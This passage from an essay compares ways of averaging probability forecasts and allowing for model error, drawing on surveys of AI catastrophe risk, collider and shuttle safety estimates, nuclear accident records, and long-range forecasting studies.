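Alexander's coin example works because the number of civilizations is a fact about the universe, and we want to know how probable its possible values are. Bates's calculation has probabilities as both its inputs and its output, so averaging them doesn't create the same paradox. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is the average, 18%.

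The two experts' estimates show why the arithmetic mean is right in such a case. Suppose two urns hold 1,000 balls each, with one red ball in the first and 100 in the second, and a coin toss decides which urn to draw from in each round. Over many rounds, 5.05% of the balls drawn will be red. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds would be willing to sell a ticket that pays $100 on red for $1.04, and would lose about $4 per ticket on average.

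Bates's results fail a simple version of this test. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, the overall risk must be at least 2.5%, even if every other world is safe, so it can't be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%, within a factor of two of the Future Fund's 15%.

Multiplying the arithmetic mean answers to each question gives the same 9.7% as the simulation, apart from a small difference due to missing answers, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the draws are independent. The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this property. Bates used it for the survey averages in the table, which multiply to 18.7%, and again on the finished products, which gave 1.6%. These results differ by a factor of about 12 because the averaging came before the multiplication in one case and after it in the other.

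Bates mildly defends the geometric mean as a reasonable summary but cares much more about the distribution. That distribution shows how people's opinions differ, but Bates reads it as showing how likely different worlds are. Suppose one respondent answers 50% because the outcome seems to depend on luck. Another also answers 50%, but thinks the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. The survey recorded only single numbers, so these two answers look identical, and some respondents complained that they could not report a split view. If all 42 respondents had held the second view on every question, the survey would have shown no spread.

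Bates advises funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a safe world or a dangerous one. A homeowner who hears that the risk of fire is 10% a year, for example, will buy expensive insurance. If the homeowner then learns that the risk is 50% in houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% in the rest, it makes sense to find out who did the wiring. Until then, 10% is still the right figure for pricing the insurance. The advice is good when the difference in risk comes from a fact that somebody can check. In the survey, experts and other respondents differed most on whether an AI with the opportunity to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity. That step is a sensible place to look for such a fact, though the survey alone can't show that one exists.

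### Shuffling people's answers

Drawing each answer from a different person also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are unrelated. In an extreme example from a commenter on the essay, one person gives 10% at each of the six steps and another gives 99%, so their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%.

| How the two views are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the arithmetic mean | 47% |
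| Shuffle the answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds | 0.4% |

Only one shuffled forecast in 64 takes all six answers from the worried person. The rest contain at least one answer of 10%, so the worried person's worldview falls from half the weight to 1/64.

Real respondents disagree less consistently than that. Bates checked the correlations between answers and found more positive ones than chance would produce, mostly involving the difficulty of building safe systems, but judged them too weak to overturn the result. At a reader's suggestion, Bates then tested this directly by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together before averaging. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to about 17.3%. Bates considered this tolerable for an estimate that was only meant to be right within an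 order of magnitude. That is fair for the 2.3%, but the 17.3% is slightly above the Future Fund's 15%, which Bates had used the survey to argue was ten times too high.

A few low answers also strongly influence the result. After another reader worried about outliers, Bates reran the simulation without the lowest tenth of the answers, about four per question, and the headline estimate rose to around 7%. A hasty answer of 1% lowers the result as much as a carefully considered one.

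### When forecasters disagree about ordinary events

Forecasters have good reason to use the geometric mean of odds when they combine people's predictions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining predictions from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They scored each method with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored better than both the arithmetic mean and the median.

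Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's forecasts for typical over- or underconfidence, then averaged the log odds. This method's Brier score was 26.7% better than that of a simple average, and it outperformed the simple average on 86% of the questions. Part of that gain presumably came from the correction, so the figure overstates the benefit of averaging log odds alone.

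Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, citing the geopolitical study and a comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The Brier scores in that comparison were:

| | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
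| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds ranks first in both columns, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about twice as much as changing the averaging method.

Sevilla's *Aggregating forecasts* also gives a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the two AI experts see new evidence and agree that it doubles the odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean of odds, the donor gets the same answer whether she averages first and then doubles the odds, or doubles each expert's odds and then averages. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 9.6% and doubling first gives 9.2%. Statisticians call this consistency external Bayesianity. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because evidence of danger should also make the donor trust the expert who expected danger a little more. If she adjusts the experts' weights for that, the arithmetic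 mean gives 9.6% in either order.

All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved, and few of them involve risks around 0.1%. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% have Brier scores that differ by about 0.0001. Hundreds of questions can therefore show which average works well between 5% and 95% but provide very little evidence about the range where estimates of extinction risk disagree most.

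The geometric mean may do well for a reason that applies less to AI forecasts. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who followed the same stream of news but stopped reading at different times. Averaging log odds did best, because the most extreme forecasts usually came from the people who had read the most. It is plausible that extreme forecasts are better informed in an election, where someone who says 1% in the final week has probably seen the polls. This is much less plausible for AI extinction, where someone who writes "1 in a million" may only mean that it won't happen.

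Many forecasters also extremize, raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 to push the result away from 50%. This makes sense when people have separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone who knows both pieces of evidence should say 10%, which is lower than either estimate. On recent Metaculus questions, a power of 1.5 did slightly better than no extremizing, though the best power changes as a group becomes better calibrated. That power would turn the two AI experts' pooled estimate of 1.04% into 0.11%, almost the lower expert's figure, and the AI project would rank below the malaria charity. Extremizing is hard to justify for estimates of AI risk, because the people who make them have mostly read the same arguments.

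### What goes wrong in decisions

Ord, although he co-authored the Fermi paradox work, objects to using the geometric mean of odds to decide what to do. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a certain prize worth 10 and a chance of one worth 500. Two experts put that chance at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean, so only the arithmetic mean favors taking it. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the geometric mean makes the gamble a bad choice even for a prize a thousand times larger, although an equally trusted expert still gives it a 10% chance. If one expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, so that expert can veto any gamble. Ord finds this crazy, and he is right when the stakes are high.

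*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes another problem with the geometric mean of odds, which is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. The three can be scaled up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third without any scaling.

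But averaging probabilities can also mislead, as another of Ord's examples shows. One expert puts an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of about 10 and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. The safe procedure is to calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate and then average the results.

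Sometimes no method of averaging estimates gives the right answer. Ord imagines dealing a jack, a queen and a king to three players, with the highest card winning. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately estimates that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two estimates is still 50%.

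### Choosing an average

The right average depends on what the person wants to know:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How likely is the event, if one of several models is right and each has a known chance of being the right one? | Arithmetic mean, weighted by those chances |
| What should a group of similarly informed forecasters predict together? | Geometric mean of odds |
| What does a typical member of the group think? | Median |
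| How many lives, years or dollars should a decision-maker expect? | Calculate the amount under each estimate, then take the weighted arithmetic mean |

Sevilla makes much the same exception for models with incompatible assumptions, and suggests the median when a group includes badly calibrated outliers that nobody can identify and remove. Choosing a method is harder when experts have each considered everyone else's arguments and still disagree by a factor of 100. People who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent seem to be using two different models, rather than making noisy estimates from a shared one. A donor who can't tell which camp is right should therefore start from the arithmetic mean, weighted by how much they trust each camp.

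Averaging the cost per life across different risk estimates can make a project look less cost-effective than it is. In the worked funding estimate, the $10 million project saves 80,000 expected lives at $125 each if the risk is 10%, and 800 at $12,500 each if the risk is 0.1%. The average of the two costs is about $6,300 per life, which is worse than the $5,000 benchmark. But a donor who gives the two estimates equal weight should expect to save 40,400 lives, the average of 80,000 and 800, so the cost per expected life is $248.

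At $10 million, the project beats the benchmark with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds, so the donor doesn't have to choose between them. At $50 million, the project would cost about $1,200 per life using the arithmetic mean and about $6,000 using the geometric mean, and the decision would depend on which mean the donor used.

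## Very small and very large probabilities

A scientist who calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster is assuming that the calculation is right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong, the one in a billion figure is of very little use for judging the danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) turned this observation into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. The problem matters for AI because people on both sides of the debate have published figures very close to 0% or 100%.

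### The chance that the argument is wrong

Call the catastrophe X and the argument about it A. The probability of the catastrophe is:

*P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)*

A safety study gives only the first of these four quantities. Suppose its estimate of the risk is one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed.

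| | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 99.9% | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the study's figure. Nearly all of it comes from model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind a probability is wrong. If the scientists refined their work and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

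Ord and colleagues use almost the same example, but set the risk if there is a flaw at 0.1% instead of 1%, which gives a total of just over one in a million. Nobody calculated either figure for this risk, and the choice between them changes the total by a factor of ten.

The formula is a weighted arithmetic mean, which suits a donor who can't tell which of two models is right. Here one model is the argument, and the other is whatever the donor would believe without it. The correction hardly matters in the middle of the scale, perhaps moving a risk from 10% to 10.001%, and extra uncertainty could lower such a risk as easily as raise it. But allowing for model error raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers an estimate of 99.99% for the opposite reason.

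### How often careful arguments fail

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactivity produces heat, so rechecking his calculation would not have revealed the mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

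For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues rely on rough comparisons:

- Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

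The retraction rate probably understates how often papers contain serious mistakes, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The 11% figure is too high, since a rounding error seldom changes whether an experiment is judged safe. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw therefore seems a reasonable guess for a careful paper in a mature science, but too low for an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

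### Particle colliders

Physicists have several times had to estimate the chance that an experiment would destroy the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument was based on the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space all the time, and it took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit.

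The experts had in fact missed a flaw in their safety argument. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original bound, so the flaw gave no reason to shut the collider down.

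The next dispute was about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole. The main safety paper gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety paper, spoke at Oxford of a probability below 1 in 10^40, and points out that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

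Ord and colleagues asked what the collider's supporters would have to believe. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

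The safety paper made three arguments in sequence that tiny black holes would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that they evaporate at once. If they don't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous, which known physics makes unlikely. If they lasted and lost their charge, cosmic rays would already have created black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail once in a million times. The arguments share some physics, so the real figure is probably higher, but three arguments are still much better protection than a single argument that concludes with a very small probability.

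### Space shuttles and nuclear reactors

Engineers also estimate small probabilities, and some of their machines have run long enough to test the estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, compared estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle.

| | Chance of losing the shuttle, per flight |
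|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% at the engineers' figure. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The range safety officer had instead started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought special care might get the failure rate a little below 1 in 100.

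Engineers' estimates were not always reliable. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300. Even the estimate of 1 in 100 for the whole shuttle was probably too low. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of shuttle experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the program, and found that it barely improved over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. That may be too pessimistic, since the shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely, and at that level of risk it would have had only a 12% chance of doing so.

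The formula can't help people who greatly overestimate how reliable an argument is, and only a large allowance for error would have corrected the managers' figure. Someone who gave their argument a 1% chance of being wrong, and put the risk at 1 in 100 if it was wrong, would have estimated an overall risk of about 1 in 9,000, still more than 100 times too low. With a 50% chance of error, the estimate would have been 1 in 200.

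Reactor designers estimate risk by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses the Fukushima plant in Japan to show how badly this can go wrong. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, 12 of them would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

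Raju then tests companies' published figures for three reactor designs, which ranged from one core-damage accident in 10 million years of operation to one in 1.4 million. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total and had eight such accidents, or one every 1,900 years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gets the same rate from a longer list of accidents up to 2021, although it counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one.

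*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), written for the US nuclear regulator, objects that a worldwide count of meltdowns treats all reactors as identical and ignores decades of improvements. The companies' figures were also for newer designs than the reactors that melted. Raju replies that the figures are almost impossible to reconcile with the record even if safety has improved exponentially. The comparison is good evidence that the method can produce numbers that are far too low, but it doesn't establish the actual risk of a new reactor.

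Less extreme estimates have held up better. US nuclear plants' own estimates of their accident risk average about 1 in 20,000 a year. The American record of one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years is consistent with an annual risk anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the first major study, published in 1975, underestimated the risk by a factor of 4 to 10. The study had not covered poor control-room instruments, a main cause of the accident at Three Mile Island, or harmful actions by operators, such as those at Chernobyl.

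Space rockets show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a thorough analysis of known dangers would have given. The factor was about 10 for the first Soviet Soyuz-type rockets and about 3 for the American Atlas. There was almost no gap for the Delta rocket, which was based on an earlier model whose faults engineers had already found. The unknown dangers were largest where the technology was newest, so risk estimates for advanced AI should include a large allowance for them.

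Risk calculations can disagree even after a disaster has happened. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared reactors of the same generation in Japan and the United States. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the calculated risk for the Japanese plants was about a tenth of that for the American plants. Differences in equipment explain some of this gap, but much of it seems to come from analysts' choices of data and assumptions.

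### Compton and the burning atmosphere

People who write about extinction often repeat a story that, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton let the work go ahead because the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere was below three in a million. Other versions put the chance at one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Both versions come from a single magazine interview that Compton gave 14 years after the test.

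In 1942 Edward Teller asked colleagues whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, did the calculation. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

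The odds appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly*. In the usually quoted passage, Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Horgan's account gives the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million. When another scientist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of a fire. Bethe also said Compton had never seen the calculations. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what anyone calculated in 1945.

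The physicists' written work is more informative. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy lost as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who says that at one temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and that the three physicists found this uncomfortably close. No bomb they were considering could have got nearly that hot.

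An error large enough to use up a margin of 1.6 was quite possible. In 1954 designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release 4 to 8 megatons, and it released 15. They had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The case against a burning atmosphere is strong because other people repeatedly redid the analysis. At Teller's request, Gregory Breit's group started again from first principles in the early 1950s and reached the same conclusion. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a later computer study at the Livermore laboratory, in which scientists assumed reaction rates well above the measured ones and a 375-megaton explosion. The burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

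In May 2025, Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a *Guardian* report, repeats Compton's figure of one in three million. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

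Asking companies to publish their reasoning is sensible, since other people could then look for flaws. But the comparison with Bethe's question makes the AI number sound better founded than it is. Bethe was asking about a known reaction, and later physicists measured how readily it happens. Nobody can yet make such measurements on an AI that doesn't exist. When Tegmark explained the danger on Democracy Now! in July 2026, he used an analogy with zoos, where the smarter species is outside the cages. The analogy gives a reason to worry about control, but it can't show whether the chance of losing control is 90% or 30%.

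### One in 5 million and 99.99%

The philosopher David Thorstad and Roman Yampolskiy are near opposite ends of the range of published estimates for AI catastrophe. Thorstad gave the lowest figure of Carlsmith's reviewers, a 1 in 5 million chance of catastrophe by 2070. He argues that a catastrophe requires AI systems to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but that Carlsmith shows at most that power would be useful for many goals.

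Yampolskiy's figure is often given as 99%, though Scribner reports 99.99%. He argues that nobody has shown that people can control an AI far more capable than themselves, and that any method of control would have to work indefinitely without a fatal mistake.

Both arguments may be good without supporting such extreme numbers. If Thorstad is right, an important argument for a high risk fails, but that alone doesn't make the risk as low as 1 in 5 million. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody can guarantee control, but people often manage without guarantees. Thorstad's figure also covers about 50 years, while Yampolskiy's argument has no end date. Over a long enough period, even a small steady risk becomes large, and 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 99% after about 460 years.

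Model error affects both figures. The doubts in this table are illustrative:

| Starting figure | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 5 million | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00012% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 5% | 90% |

In the first row, a 1% chance that Thorstad is wrong multiplies Thorstad's figure by 2,500. In the worked funding estimate, this lowers the cost per expected life saved from $62.5 million to $25,000, which is still five times the malaria charity's $5,000. With 5% as the alternative probability, the two options would cost the same per expected life saved if the chance that Thorstad is wrong were about 5%. So Thorstad could be far too confident about the probability and still be right about where to send the money.

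At the other end, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 99.99% to 90% raises the cost per expected life only from about $12.50 to $14. But it raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, which is a large difference for someone deciding whether to spend a career on AI safety or give up on it.

Either of them could reply that the published figure already allows for mistakes. The formula corrects the result of an argument, so applying it to a credence that already includes such doubts would count them twice. But they would then be claiming that their own reasoning is extremely reliable. If the risk would be 5% should Thorstad be wrong, it can be as low as 1 in 5 million only if arguments like his fail less than once in 250,000 times. NASA's managers were wrong about a machine they had already flown two dozen times. It is hard to believe that anyone reasoning about future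 AI is so much more reliable, and the same objection applies to a 99.99% forecast of doom.

### Why a minimum probability for everything fails

The formula doesn't specify what probability to use if the argument fails. The first two rows of the table differ only in that probability, and their totals differ by a factor of about 400. A skeptic may think that without Thorstad's argument, AI is just one more unproven danger with a risk of 0.01%. Someone persuaded by Carlsmith would use 5% or more. This is the same disagreement they started with, and pointing out that arguments can be flawed won't settle it.

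Setting a floor, a minimum probability for any danger that a person can't rule out, can produce large overestimates. titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

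Smaller floors have the same problem. titotal quotes a forum post about technology for deflecting asteroids, which people could also use to steer one into the Earth. The writer thought it overconfident to put the chance of this happening within a century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replies that very few people want to kill everyone, that the attackers would need many others to help them, and that hitting the Earth is much harder than missing it. A floor would make these facts irrelevant, even though they describe what the disaster would require.

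The effect of a probability floor also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If every way for humanity to end this century gets at least 1 in 10,000, a list of 20,000 ways adds up to at least 200%. Dividing "AI kills everyone" by the day of the week it happens would multiply its floor by seven.

Critics objected that the argument made by Ord and colleagues had this fault too, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody has described how it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The reply doesn't carry over to AI, because people have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and a critic has to explain why those are unlikely.

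*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch. It addresses the worry that acting on tiny chances of enormous harm would rule out almost everything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most published figures, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks those figures are hundreds of times too high.

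A very low probability estimate can still be reasonable if the probability would stay low even if the main argument for it failed. For example, it is reasonable to give a lottery ticket a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, although the chance that the draw is rigged may be much higher, because there is no reason to think that a rigged draw would favor that particular ticket. The collider physicists were aiming for the same kind of robustness with their second and third arguments.

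A skeptic about AI risk could try the same approach. Suppose there are three separate reasons to think that AI won't cause a catastrophe, each sufficient by itself and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reasons are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is 5%, the total risk is 1 in 20,000, which is low enough for a donor to choose the malaria charity with some confidence. Getting down to 1 in 5 million would take more than five such reasons. They would also have to be independent, and Carlsmith's reviewers tended to be high or low on every premise at once, which suggests that such reasons are hard to find.

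## The record on rare events and on AI progress

Forecasts of wars, elections and test results can be scored, unlike forecasts of human extinction. With enough of a person's forecasts, we could check whether events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but very few people have made enough forecasts about rare events. The clearest forecasting errors of recent years are about AI, which has repeatedly done things that good forecasters thought unlikely.

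### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and is exactly right. On average three of them will happen, but there is still about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that none will. So 300 forecasts without a single event are only just enough to suggest that 1% was too high. Lower probabilities need much longer records:

| True chance of each event | Forecasts needed before a record with no events has only a 5% chance |
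|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The break-even risk in the worked funding estimate is 0.25%. Showing from experience alone that a class of dangers is less likely than that would require about 1,200 examples, none of which happened.

It takes fewer forecasts to detect that a forecaster's probabilities are too low. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 events that actually have a 1% chance, there is an 80% chance that at least two of them will happen. If 0.1% were right, that chance would be only about 4%.

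Real sets of AI forecasts are smaller than this. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. If each of the 69 had concerned an event with a 1% chance of happening, there would have been an even chance that none of the events happened. The questions also depend on one another, because the same few AI models determine many of the answers. One surprise about how fast those models improve can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, so 69 questions may provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

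Estimates of the largest dangers can be checked against only one world's history. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years, so the absence of one is weak evidence against 5%.

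### Brier scores and log scores

The choice of scoring rule also affects whether a bad low forecast shows up. Most tournaments use the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score, which depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a forecast *f*, it is:

*−ln(f) if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't*

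Lower is better on both. Both are also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. But they treat small probabilities very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |

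If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score only 2% worse than one who gave it 1%, but a log score 50% worse. Averaged over many forecasts where the right figure is 1%, saying 0.1% worsens the Brier score as much as saying 50.9% when the right figure is 50%, which hardly anyone would call a mistake. It worsens the log score as much as saying 58% instead of 50%.

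Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score when the aim is to stop forecasters from missing cataclysms. But a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. To avoid this, the team counted every 0% in their data as 1%, which also erased any difference between 1% and one in a million. The log score also can't make up for a lack of events. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores only 0.009 better per question than one who says 1%.

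Rounding forecasts has a similar problem. In the geopolitical tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, rounding made most individual forecasts only slightly less accurate. For example, rounding 94% to 90% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. The loss was detectable because the tournament was so large. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the best forecasters often distinguish more degrees of uncertainty, so rounding probably hurts them most. Near zero, rounding can remove all the information in a forecast, as it did in Tetlock's long-range study.

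### Forecasts over 25 years

Most forecasting tournaments cover the next year or two, but people who estimate AI risk usually look decades ahead. The study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few tests of forecasts that far out. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. All the forecasts could be checked by 2022.

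The samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores. "Base rate" means assigning every country a probability equal to how often such events later happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

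| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better than the generalists, even 25 years out. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, being a specialist made no difference, and both groups' errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

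Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists. They had expected the opposite, because people who study a danger benefit in their careers if it seems important, a complaint critics also make about AI safety researchers. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for generalists (37 of 83). Specialists also missed fewer real cases. In forecasts about borders, the false-alarm rates were 24% for specialists and 27% for generalists.

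One explanation for the difference is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody understands as well why borders move. AI catastrophe seems closer to the border questions, because it depends on how governments and companies behave and on systems that don't exist yet. But the nuclear result is weaker evidence than its five cases of a country going nuclear suggest, because they come from only three countries. Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists. India and Pakistan also tested one after the other in 1998, so a person who foresaw the first test had a good chance of predicting the second.

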